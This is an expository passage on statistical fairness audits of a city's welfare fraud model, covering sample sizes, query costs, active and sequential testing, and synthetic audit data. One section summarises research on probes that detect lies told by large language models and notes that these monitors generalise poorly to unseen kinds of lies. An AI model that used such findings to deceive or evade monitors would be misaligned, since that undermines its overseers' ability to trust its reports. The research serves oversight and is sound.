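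Some groups are too small for an audit to detect disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that when 90% of a population receives an unfavourable decision, a group of fewer than 35 people cannot provide statistically significant evidence of disadvantage, even if every member receives that decision. This minimum applies to the most extreme disparity, and an auditor needs far more people to detect a small one.

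A subgroup with 2% of the city's claimants has 1,200 members, which is enough to detect a 3-point gap if the auditor compares all of them with about 4,400 other claimants. With only 1,200 others, power falls to about 64%. A 1.5-point gap is too small to detect reliably, because even a comparison with all 58,800 other claimants would have only about 36% power. The records would still show exactly how often the model flagged these 1,200 people last year, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance in who happened to claim.

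The auditor could pool three years of records to reach the roughly 3,600 needed. This works only if the city used the same model throughout and may still lawfully hold the older files. Long-term claimants would also appear several times, and three records of one person provide less information than records of three people. Health data can have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a comparison based on 43 and 31 hospital encounters from only 38 and 24 patients. If pooling isn't possible, the auditor should publish the interval for the subgroup and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have found, here about 2.7 points.

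Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is almost two in three. Cen and Alur warn that ordinary statistical guarantees fail when auditors reuse data across tests. A standard correction divides the 5% risk among the 20 tests, which nearly doubles the required sample, to about 3,400 per group. Choosing a few subgroups in advance, for reasons the auditor can explain, is better than requesting enough data to search all of them.

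Researchers have proposed scores that account for group size. One multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point gap for the 2% subgroup would count as 0.6 points. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for the groups that most need protection. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain, so a gap with an interval from 0.9 to 5.1 points would score 0.9. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating gaps, but a score of zero can mean either that a group is treated equally or that there were too few records to tell. The auditor should therefore always publish the interval with the score.

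### How uncertain fairness figures are in practice

Auditors have often published a single figure and compared it with a fixed limit. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues showed why this is risky in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018). In a well-known German credit dataset, they divided the minority's rate of favourable decisions by the majority's and got 0.77, below the 0.8 limit that US regulators have used. The confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data did not establish a breach. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), Besse and colleagues warn that such estimates may be unstable when group sizes are very unequal.

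Comparing error rates takes even more data, because the auditor can use only some of the records. To compare how often a model catches real fraud in two groups, for example, the auditor can use only claimants known to have committed fraud. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated this kind of comparison in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* The smaller group made up 20% of the data, 20% of each group were positive cases, and the model caught 95% of the positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. They needed at least 96,000 records with known outcomes to be 95% sure of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point. The test sets they took from fairness research had between 40 and 13,730 records.

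That figure, which sometimes leads people to despair of audits, is the number of records needed to measure the size of the gap precisely. Detecting the same gap would take about 8,000 records, by the formula for unequal groups. An auditor should ask for the larger number only if the decision at stake depends on the gap's exact size. Ji and colleagues also found that they could reduce errors by combining a few records whose outcomes were known with many whose outcomes were not. This has a drawback under the GDPR, since the auditor would process many more people's records to avoid having to find out more outcomes.

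More recent work shows how easily borderline results change. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS reoffending data at random 20 times. For one small subgroup, a fixed limit of 10 points indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. In *Same Model, Different People*, researchers ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit changed, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts did.

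More records don't help if the auditor makes the wrong comparison. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated fair cities and tested them without accounting for legitimate differences between areas. The share of cities wrongly flagged as unfair rose from 11% to 21.4% as the sample grew from 400 to 1,600. When the test accounted for those differences, the share stayed near 5%. An auditor who has left out such differences needs data on them rather than records on more people.

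### Writing the necessity justification

*SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, recommends documenting why each choice about data is necessary and proportionate, and says that a meaningful gain should justify any additional data. Auditors can measure that gain as an increase in statistical power. Doubling the sample from 1,770 to 3,540 per group would raise power from 80% to about 98%. Doubling it again would add only about 2 points, which could hardly justify using another 7,080 files.

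A written justification should contain:

- the audit question, the groups, the period and the measure
- the smallest gap the audit must detect, and why a gap of that size matters
- the accepted risk of a false alarm and the chosen power
- the expected rates and where they come from
- the formula, the result and any correction for a small population
- the sampling method, who draws the sample and what they must know about people beforehand
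- the subgroups chosen in advance, and those too small to judge
- an allowance for unusable files, and any rule for stopping early

In the welfare case, the core of it might read: "The audit will run 1,770 files from each group through the model. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A gap of that size would mean 270 extra people flagged each year. Half as many files would reduce the chance of detecting it to about 51%."

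A sample size chosen by habit is often a round number, such as 1,000 records, or a fixed share of the population, such as 10%. Neither is a good guide to what an audit needs, because statistical power depends mainly on the number of people in each group and the size of the gap. Another warning sign is a total with no figure for the smaller group. Auditors can also request too much data by trying to detect a gap too small for anyone to act on. Under the formula, detecting a gap of half a percentage point takes about 57,700 people per group, over six times the number in the city's smaller group.

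The auditee has the opposite incentive, and Cen and Alur show how the law can strengthen it. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify how much past data employers must provide. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data prove otherwise, an employer benefits from handing over very little. If the auditor instead required the employer to show that any gap is below a stated limit, the employer would have a reason to provide enough data.

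If the city offered a "representative sample" of 500 claimants, the auditor would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. If the audit missed the gap, the city could announce that an independent audit had found no significant difference. Before accepting any sample size, the auditor should ask the city how large a gap an audit of that size could detect, and include the answer in the published report.

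## What queries cost and how to use fewer of them

The fees for running 3,540 files through a model are often small. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $25 per million tokens of output. If the city's fraud model cost the same, and each file took 1,000 tokens to submit and 50 to answer, all 3,540 queries would cost about $22. Paying people to prepare and analyse the queries would cost far more. An auditor therefore seldom needs to use fewer queries to save on fees. Better reasons are that the auditee limits the number of queries, or that each query contains somebody's file.

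### Who pays for what

Fees for querying language models range from cents to thousands of dollars per audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether a reseller of model access runs the model it advertises. Each audit takes 250 requests and costs less than 5 US cents, and the verdict was right in over 99.5% of trials. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, an AI agent that checks benchmark tasks for errors costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks. *LongSearchEval* (2026) budgets $2,943 for evaluating how well models search the web, and more than a third of that pays for grading the answers. A parity audit avoids the grading cost because the auditor only has to count flags.

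Auditors can estimate these fees beforehand. The three main audits in *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines whether models have really improved themselves, cost $1,465, and generating answers was the largest expense. Nearly the whole bill depends on the number of test cases, attempts per case and model versions, and on the average answer length. Small pilots costing $2 in total exposed four of the seven ways the method could fail. An auditor of the welfare model could run a similar pilot on invented claimants before using real files.

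Staff time is harder to estimate and much more expensive. The best public figure comes from Meta (2024), which had more than 40 people supporting the first audit of Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act. They spent over 20,000 hours producing documents, answering requests and meeting the auditor, which is about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A single parity question should take a tiny fraction of that time, because the audit covered dozens of legal duties and Meta has an interest in showing how seriously it took the audit.

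Meta did not publish the auditor's fee, and such fees are rarely public. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. The better-known €58.2 million that the European Commission charged the largest platforms in 2024 (Euronews, 2025) pays for the Commission's own supervision, not for the audits.

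A hired auditor passes its costs on to the auditee. A non-profit or a newspaper pays for its own staff, lawyers, computing and queries, while the auditee pays for preparing access. In the welfare case, the city would have to extract the files, replace names with codes, set up a secure computer and have its lawyers check the disclosure. If this preparation took the city 10 working days and the audit itself took the auditor 20, at €500 a day, the total cost would be €15,000 before query fees. The access agreement should specify who pays if the city's first export is unusable. Cen and Alur consider black-box audits cheaper than those that inspect a system's inner workings.

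Query limits can hinder an audit more than fees do. *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a model has "forgotten" certain data, needs between 6,240 and 31,200 queries per audit, and its design accounts for the fact that many interfaces limit or bill each call. If the city allowed 100 queries a day, running 3,540 files would take 36 days, and the city might update the model in that time.

Several auditors can share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each auditor sends its own queries and gives the others only totals. These are enough to calculate a parity gap, so nobody has to pass on an individual's file. However, one auditor's false totals could distort the joint result.

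### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor testing whether birthplace itself affects the result can save most of the queries by submitting pairs of files that are identical except for birthplace. Claimants chosen at random differ in many other ways, and the auditor needs a large sample to average out those differences. Suppose that changing the birthplace to a country outside the EU caused the model to flag an extra 3% of files and never removed a flag. About 265 pairs, or 530 queries, would give the auditor an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 3,540 queries for two separate groups. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single changed flag proves that it uses birthplace. With 150 pairs, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change if 2% of files were affected.

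Testing pairs of files that differ only in birthplace takes fewer queries because it answers a narrower question than comparing flag rates does. If the city has removed birthplace from the model's inputs, both files in a pair will always get the same result, however unequal the flag rates are. The auditor could instead change something that often goes with birthplace, such as how many years a claimant has lived in the country, but the city might have a legitimate reason to use that. If the auditor invents the pairs, some files may be unrealistic, and the model may treat them in ways it never treats real ones.

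### Choosing the next query

Auditors can also save queries by using each answer to choose the next query. Suppose the auditor knows that the model flags every claimant whose rent exceeds a certain percentage of income, but doesn't know the percentage. The auditor first submits a claimant who spends 50% of income on rent. If the model flags this claimant, the limit is lower, so the auditor tries 25%. Seven such queries are enough to find the limit among 100 possible percentages. The auditor can then apply the rule to all 60,000 claimants and calculate both groups' flag rates without another query.

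Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, extend this idea to more complicated models. Their auditor knows what type of model the company uses, but not which particular one, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find all models of that type that agree with every answer so far.
2. Calculate the largest and smallest parity gap among them.
3. If the two are close enough, report the midpoint and stop.
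4. Otherwise, send the query that leaves the least work to do even if the model gives the least helpful answer, then return to step 1.

For some simple models, an auditor who learns the model actively can halve the permitted error with a roughly constant number of extra queries, whereas random sampling needs four times as many queries. But Yan and Zhang show that finding the best query takes an impractical amount of computing, so they also offer a faster method that may need somewhat more queries. Both methods depend on knowing the type of model. If the city used a different type than the auditor assumed, the true gap could lie outside the calculated range.

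*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to language models with a method called BAFA. Language models are too complex for an auditor to list all the possibilities, so BAFA trains two small language models to imitate the answers received so far. It adjusts one to show the largest plausible gap between groups and the other to show the smallest, then queries the texts on which the two disagree most.

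The researchers measured how much better a system ranked texts about one group than texts about another, and counted the queries needed to get within 0.02 of the true difference (on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking). For a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately given a large bias, BAFA needed 144 queries and random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on guessing people's occupations from biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05 on the same test, BAFA needed 148 and random sampling 212, and random sampling did better for roughly the first 100 queries.

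These savings amount to little money. Even at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, 5,800 extra queries of 500 tokens each, with very short answers, would cost less than $20. BAFA also needs expensive graphics processors for its repeated training. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. The method makes more sense if the auditee allows only a few hundred queries.

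Choosing queries in this way can also expose the model, because an auditor who works out how it behaves may end up with a usable copy. This gives the auditee a reason to object. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, therefore learn only how the model's answers compare between groups. In their experiments, they estimated the gap between groups accurately while several different models still fitted the answers. They also prove that picking a limited set of such comparisons to identify the model is computationally hard. However, their results point to a trade-off between keeping the model confidential and auditing it reliably.

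### Testing as the files arrive

With a sample size fixed in advance, an auditor would need about 290 people per group to detect an 8-point gap between flag rates of 10% and 18%. Nobody knows the gap beforehand, so an auditor who wants to detect a 3-point gap has to plan for 1,770 per group. Releasing the files in batches would let the auditor stop early if the gap turned out to be large.

The auditor can't repeat an ordinary test after each batch without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%, just as testing many subgroups does. The auditor would stop at the first apparent gap, even if it would have disappeared with later batches. With ten equal batches, the overall risk rises to about 19%. If the auditor could continue indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

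Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets that the model is unfair. For a simple version in the welfare case, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1, puts half into betting that the model flags people born outside the EU more often, and puts the other half into betting the opposite. Each round uses the files of two unrelated claimants, one from each group:

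- If the model flags only the person born outside the EU, the first half grows by 15% and the second shrinks by 15%.
- If it flags only the other person, the reverse happens.
- If it flags both or neither, nothing changes.

The auditor reports a gap as soon as either half reaches €20. If the model flags both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and neither half grows on average. By Ville's inequality, a half that starts at €0.50 then has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching €20, and the chance that either half does is at most 5%. These limits hold however often the auditor checks the results, so the auditor may stop after any batch.

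A stake of 15% suits a gap of about 3 points, but at 30% the auditor's money would slowly shrink even though the gap was real. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the stake after every round using earlier results. The table uses a simpler fixed stake of 15% and stops at 2,400 people per group, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

| True gap | Files per group, fixed design | Files per group, betting (average) |
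|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1,770 | about 400 |
| 3 points | 1,770 | about 1,440 |
| No gap | 1,770 | almost 2,400 |

Betting therefore uses fewer files if the model is clearly unfair and more if it is fair. A data protection officer should ask for the maximum number of files as well as the average, because the city may have to release the maximum. Medical researchers often use an older method, planning a few tests in advance and making the early ones very strict. With four planned tests, the maximum would be only about 1,810 files per group, although the auditor would usually need more than 400 to detect an 8-point gap. This method is better if the city can deliver four equal batches, while betting is better if files arrive irregularly or the auditor wants to keep monitoring the model.

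Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a standard test on data about credit defaults, US census respondents and health insurance. Repeating the standard test after each batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. In the few cases where the uncorrected test was faster than betting, its false-alarm rate was above 50%. They also tried a correction that halves the permitted risk of a false alarm with every batch. The corrected test generally kept false alarms under control but took longer than betting to detect unfairness. When the model changed partway through, even the corrected test sometimes exceeded the permitted risk, while betting did not.

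Extensions of the method let auditors ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance, though detecting an 8-point gap while tolerating 3 is about as hard as detecting a 5-point gap. Auditors can also correct for a sample that doesn't represent the population, if they know how likely each kind of person was to be included. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) builds on the same idea to test several streams of data at once, such as the decisions of different district offices.

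If the files run out before the bet succeeds, the published method lets the auditor draw a random number once and report unfairness if it is low enough. This is statistically sound but would be hard to defend in public, because the city could fairly complain that a random draw had decided the verdict. An auditor can leave this step out and accept a slightly smaller chance of finding a gap.

### Testing whether a model needs its data

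Data minimisation applies to the city's model as well as to the audit. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, describes how an auditor can check the model's compliance with a limited number of queries. The auditor gives one input the same value in every file and measures how many of the model's outputs change. If hardly any do, the model probably doesn't need that input.

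To test household size, for example, the auditor could set it to two people in 300 randomly chosen files. If none of the flags changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the substitution would change the flags in fewer than 1% of all files. The city would then have to explain why the model uses household size. If many flags changed, the auditor could try other values, because the method looks for any constant that could replace the real data.

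Auditing a model with 20 inputs and several possible values for each can take many queries. The researchers treat the choice of queries as the problem of a gambler dividing a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. Their algorithms direct queries towards the input and value that early results suggest will be most informative. An auditor can use them to decide whether a model meets a given standard of minimisation or, with a fixed number of queries, to measure how well it minimises data. In experiments on real prediction systems, they did significantly better than simpler methods using the same number of queries.

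The test has weaknesses as legal evidence. Rent and postcode may contain much of the same information, so the model could do without either one, but not both. An input may also change many flags without making them more accurate, in which case the model uses the data but the city may not need it. The auditor also needs files containing every input the model uses, so an audit of data minimisation can require much more personal data than the two fields needed to compare last year's flags.

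### Trading queries for access and computing

When an auditee refuses one kind of help, an auditor may be able to ask for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far this works. They varied three resources at once:

- **Access** ranged from the model's final prediction, through the raw score behind it, to the calculations in its internal layers.
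- **Data** meant the number of queries.
- **Computing** meant the size of the "probe", a neural network they trained to carry out the audit.

They trained a probe for every combination and measured its performance. An auditor could exchange one combination for another that performed equally well.

To test estimates of fairness gaps, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of them a sensitive attribute. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers with known gaps, then used them to estimate the gaps of others not included in that training. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

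Queries and computing mattered most. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, and larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Access to the model's inner workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a parity gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. In the welfare case, the auditor should therefore drop a request for the model's internal calculations before giving up files needed for the sample.

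The result was very different when the auditee cheated. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes replaced the real answer to a query with the answer to a similar query. Each replacement reversed the prediction but kept the model's apparent confidence about the same. The probe had to tell the false answers from the real ones.

It could not do this with predictions alone. Its AUROC, the chance of rating a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, even with more queries or a larger probe. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. With this extra access, more queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

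If the city returned false answers for some claimants born outside the EU, each answer would look plausible, and 3,540 answers would give the auditor a precise but wrong estimate of the gap. The auditor should ask for raw scores and compare the answers with flags that the city recorded before the audit began. The auditor could also use techniques for proving that an answer came from a particular model.

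In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. With access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, they reached an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no such access (0.90). With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. But with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and more data sometimes made this worse.

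These results can guide auditors in negotiations, but they don't provide a numerical trade-off that could be written into an agreement. The fairness and cheating experiments used tiny models and artificial data, and their charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination. Someone auditing a single city doesn't have 1,155 similar models with known gaps on which to train a probe. Even 100 queries are too few for the welfare case, because an ordinary comparison of 50 people per group would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The paper also says that other audit methods might achieve more with the same resources, and that its three tasks do not represent all audits.

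### When fewer queries do harm

Making fewer queries doesn't always reduce the amount of personal data an auditor needs. The method of Yan and Zhang assumes that the auditor already knows the population's characteristics, and BAFA selects its few hundred queries from a pool of about 50,000 texts whose groups and correct answers are known. Applied to the welfare model, such a method might query 150 files but require the auditor to hold all 60,000, including data on rent, work history and birthplace. A random sample of 3,540 files would be much easier to justify under the GDPR. The auditor should count every file it can read, including those it doesn't submit to the model.

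The city could keep the pool and let the auditor's program select files on the city's computers. That protects the claimants better, but if the city can see which files the program chooses, it can prepare its answers for those files. The auditor can avoid this by choosing from a pool of invented claimants, provided the city supplies population totals for calculating the gap.

Small audits are also easier to cheat on. The city could recognise two almost identical files arriving one after the other and give both the same answer. Sending the files in random order over several days and mixing them with other queries both make this harder. The extra queries cost the auditor a little money, but they can describe invented people and so use no personal data.

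A company can also change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang give an extreme example in which random sampling covers only half of one group. The company could then change its answers for the other half and shift the parity gap by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting anything the auditor saw. They call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate would stay accurate for any model of the assumed type that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. They show that such an audit can take more queries than measuring the gap once. The guarantee fails if the company switches to another type of model or answers dishonestly during the audit. Ajarra and Basu adapt their method to companies that falsify some answers, but it works only if the company falsifies fewer than half of the comparisons on average.

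If the city releases files in batches, it might also manipulate the audit by putting the least troubling cases first. As with drawing the sample, the auditor should supply the random numbers, and fix the order of all the files before the city releases any. The city should also not learn the running result, because it could then tell how close the auditor was to finding a gap.

Batches have one clear advantage for privacy. In the simple betting test, the auditor can delete the files after each batch, because only the two current amounts of imaginary money are needed to continue. The city could keep the submitted files and the model's answers under the claimants' codes, and the auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later changes. If the city disputed the finding, both sides could then check the original rows without the auditor having stored them.

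## Which reductions in audit data make the results wrong

Besides limiting the number of files, an auditee can protect people's privacy by removing fields, adding random noise to totals or replacing real records with artificial ones. Some of these reductions barely affect a measured parity gap, while others make it disappear. The most direct evidence comes from simulations at Oxford, where Zaccour and colleagues degraded audit data in five ways and compared each result with an audit of the full data.

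### How the simulations worked

The researchers used two US datasets. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and a model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and a model predicted who had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of the records and kept the rest for the audit, about 7,750 people in the parole data and 66,500 in the insurance data. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

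The simulated auditor compared racial groups, mainly by the parity gap in the parole data and by a gap in error rates in the insurance data. The error-rate measure combined how often the model was right about insured people and how often it was wrong about uninsured people. The original gaps were fairly small, so the researchers also created versions with large gaps by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and everyone else to the other group.

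They tested three levels of access:

- **Totals only.** The auditor receives counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts in 2021, when it investigated the tax administration's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud.
- **Records with model outputs.** The auditor receives individual records and either gets the model's predictions with them or queries the model. ProPublica had records of this kind for COMPAS.
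- **Records without model outputs.** The auditor knows the model's type and settings, trains a copy on 70% of the records received and measures the gap on the other 30%. The French group La Quadrature du Net was in a similar position in 2023, when it rebuilt a family benefit fund's fraud model and tested it on invented profiles.

### Two ways to judge an audit

The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the gap from the full audit data. They then measured the share of estimates from degraded data that fell inside that interval, which they call overlap. They also checked whether an auditor would draw the right conclusion, or instead report a gap that didn't exist, miss a real one or name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

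These two tests can disagree. Suppose the auditor in the welfare case used all 60,000 records and found a 3-point gap, with an interval from about 2.3 to 3.7 points. An estimate of 4.5 points from a sample would fall outside that interval, but the auditor would still be right that the model flags people born outside the EU more often. Overlap is also a stricter test for large datasets, because their intervals are narrower. An auditor can accept low overlap when checking only whether a gap exists, but not when deciding whether the gap exceeds a legal or contractual limit.

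The paper's tables report only overlap. Its statements about wrong conclusions rest mostly on charts, so they are less precise.

### Fewer records

When the auditor received 30% of the audit records with model outputs, about 68% of estimates fell inside the full audit's interval. With 3% of the records, only 22% did. When the true gap was −0.07 (7 percentage points), over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap in the wrong direction. An auditor using one of these samples could have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people when it disadvantaged Black people. Such reversals were very unlikely when the gap was large.

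Those percentages are higher than ordinary sampling error would produce. With the parole data's mix of groups, the standard formula gives less than 2% for 1,000 people and about 6% for 500. The study also resampled each sample and retrained the model for every split, which probably explains the difference. An auditor shouldn't treat its figures as the error rate of a single audit. But in the welfare case, the gap is smaller and only 15% of claimants belong to the smaller group, so the standard formula alone gives about 15% for a random sample of 1,000 and 23% for 500.

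Withholding the model's outputs greatly increases the number of records an auditor needs, because the auditor must use most of them to train a copy of the model. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed roughly 20,000 records instead of 7,750 (about 160% more) to get at least 90% of estimates inside the interval. If the city withheld its flags on privacy grounds, the auditor would have to ask for many more people's files. The copy's results are also likely to be misleading if the auditor has the wrong information about the model's type or settings.

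### Missing fields

Removing a field is harmless if the auditor already has the flags that the model gave to the complete files. The two-field table in the welfare case leaves out rent, household size and work history, but the gap stays the same. The results can be wrong if the auditor runs incomplete files through the model again, because the model may give them different flags.

Zaccour and colleagues tested this by removing fields one at a time, starting with those that influenced the predictions least. Each model used about 18 fields. Results became unreliable after five to seven removals in the parole data, but after only two or three in the insurance data. The parole model relied on a few strong predictors, while the insurance model relied on more fields. An auditor therefore can't apply a general rule such as removing the five weakest fields.

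Even the limit of five to seven fields is too high if the size of the gap matters. In the parole version with a large gap, removing just the weakest field left only 12% of estimates inside the full audit's interval. Removing important fields made large gaps look smaller, sometimes small enough that the auditor would have missed them.

The design of the experiment partly explains that last result. In the large-gap versions, the researchers assigned people to groups based on the model's original predictions, so anything that changes the predictions weakens their link with the groups and shrinks the gap almost automatically. In a real audit, a missing field could also widen the gap. If household size usually lowered the fraud scores of claimants born outside the EU, leaving it out would make the gap look larger than it is.

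### Gaps in one group's records

Some groups have less complete records than others. A city might lack the work history of many claimants born outside the EU because their earlier jobs were abroad. To simulate this, the researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the five most important fields, but only for the disadvantaged group.

Even a small share of missing values made the audit's estimates much less accurate. When the auditor could query the model, 72% of estimates of the gap fell inside the full audit's interval with 1% of values missing, 37% with 5% missing and 6% with 20% missing. The auditor often still reached the correct conclusion but got the size of the gap wrong.

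Missing values created an apparent disparity when the model treated the groups about equally, and made a large disparity look somewhat smaller. In their summary for general readers, Zaccour and colleagues say that incomplete data tend to hide disparities, so people should take a worrying finding seriously even if the data are imperfect. That advice is reasonable when important fields are missing for everyone, but when one group has more missing values than the other, the auditee could fairly reply that the missing values produced the gap.

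### Noise on totals

Differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to results, worked well for totals. With all the audit records, estimates became potentially unreliable only when the privacy budget ε was below 0.05, which is very strong protection. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or higher to avoid this.

The two tests disagree most here. With 1,000 people and an ε of 0.5, between 8% and 63% of estimates fell inside the full audit's interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. Yet the researchers considered it highly unlikely that an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion. Much of the imprecision came from the small sample. Even without noise, only 20% to 23% of estimates from samples of about 2,000 people in the insurance data fell inside the interval.

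The paper also says that an ε of 0.05 can be enough with more than 5,000 people. That figure may be unreliable, because the table's results for 1,000 and 5,000 people are identical in every small-gap case, which looks like a copying error.

In the welfare case, noise at an ε of 0.5 would typically change each total by two or three people. This hardly matters when the model has flagged about 1,130 claimants born outside the EU. But in a district with 20 such claimants, two of them flagged, the same noise could change the flagged rate from 10% to 0% or 20%. An auditor may therefore be able to use noisy totals for the main question but have to reject them for small subgroups.

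### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records generated to resemble real ones statistically. They appeal to auditees because they look like individual files but don't describe actual people. According to Zaccour and colleagues, auditors already use them, and the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit present them as workable.

Synthetic datasets were the worst option in the Oxford simulations, which used 100 from each of four generators. When the real gap was large, none of the estimates fell inside the full audit's interval. Data from three generators (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN) differed somewhat between the small-gap and large-gap versions but understated the disparity. In data from the fourth, PrivBayes, which uses differential privacy, the groups appeared equal whatever the real gap was. PrivBayes scored well on one measure in the small-gap parole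 data, but a generator whose data always show equal groups will look accurate whenever the true gap is close to zero.

A synthetic data generator can reproduce the distribution of each field correctly but lose the relationships between fields. For example, the city's synthetic table could have the right shares of flagged claimants (10%) and of claimants born outside the EU (15%) but treat the two as unrelated. It would then show about 900 flagged claimants born outside the EU instead of 1,130, and the parity gap would be zero.

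Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They propose that an auditor receive the real data, generate a synthetic copy, delete the originals and use the copy to test models. They tried this with an ε of 1 and a method that had won a US government competition. They concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness results, because the average error across their measures was below 10 percentage points for every model. Their parity gaps between men and women tell a different story:

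| Data and model | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| US census income, random forest | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| US census income, nearest neighbours | 17.2 points | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |
| US census income, logistic regression | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Diabetes, random forest | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

All five gaps shrank, and two large ones almost vanished. An auditor looking for a 3-point gap can't rely on estimates that are off by up to 10 points on average. These results support the Oxford finding, and they come from different generators and data in which the gaps weren't artificially enlarged. But synthetic data can also make a model look less fair. In the COMPAS data, the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicted reoffending rose from 2.5 to 8.0 points.

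According to Yuan and Wang, part of the problem is that their generator had no access to the audited models' predictions, so it couldn't preserve the link between those predictions and sex. Accuracy improved when they set it to preserve the link between sex and the true outcome. Their method helps with storage limitation, but the auditor still needs a legal basis for receiving the originals and can no longer check the copy after deleting them.

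Replacing real data with synthetic data causes the largest errors for small groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of generating synthetic data on US census data with about ten times as many white people as Black people. It measured how far the synthetic proportions differed from the real ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common). The errors were about 2 to 8 for white men and women and 8 to 17 for Black men and women.

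Even without privacy noise, a version of the AIM method had an error of 12.0 for Black men and 3.2 for white men. The method can choose a pattern of relationships that fits the majority but is wrong for the minority. Training a separate generator for each group often helped a lot. With an ε of 10, it reduced AIM's error for Black men from 8.2 to 4.4. With an ε of 1, it only reduced the error from 8.6 to 8.1, because the noise is relatively larger in a small group.

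The Oxford study didn't test AIM, which *Where to Intervene?* (2026) describes as the current state of the art for synthetic tables with differential privacy. The study therefore doesn't prove that every synthetic dataset is useless for audits. The result depends heavily on which relationships the generator has to preserve.

### When synthetic data can work

Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, designed an audit around that choice. It replaces repeated queries with a single delivery of data:

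1. The auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which group it is examining.
2. The company runs its model on some of its own records.
3. It either prepares to change values in those records at random or trains a generator on them.
4. It produces the requested number of altered or synthetic records, including the model's outputs.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap without querying the model.

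An auditor who doesn't use the company's own records may test the wrong population. In one experiment, a model trained to predict income in California had a parity gap of only 1 point between men and women there. When it was tested on people from other states, the average error was about 13 points. Someone auditing the welfare model with files from another city could make the same mistake, even if every file was real and complete.

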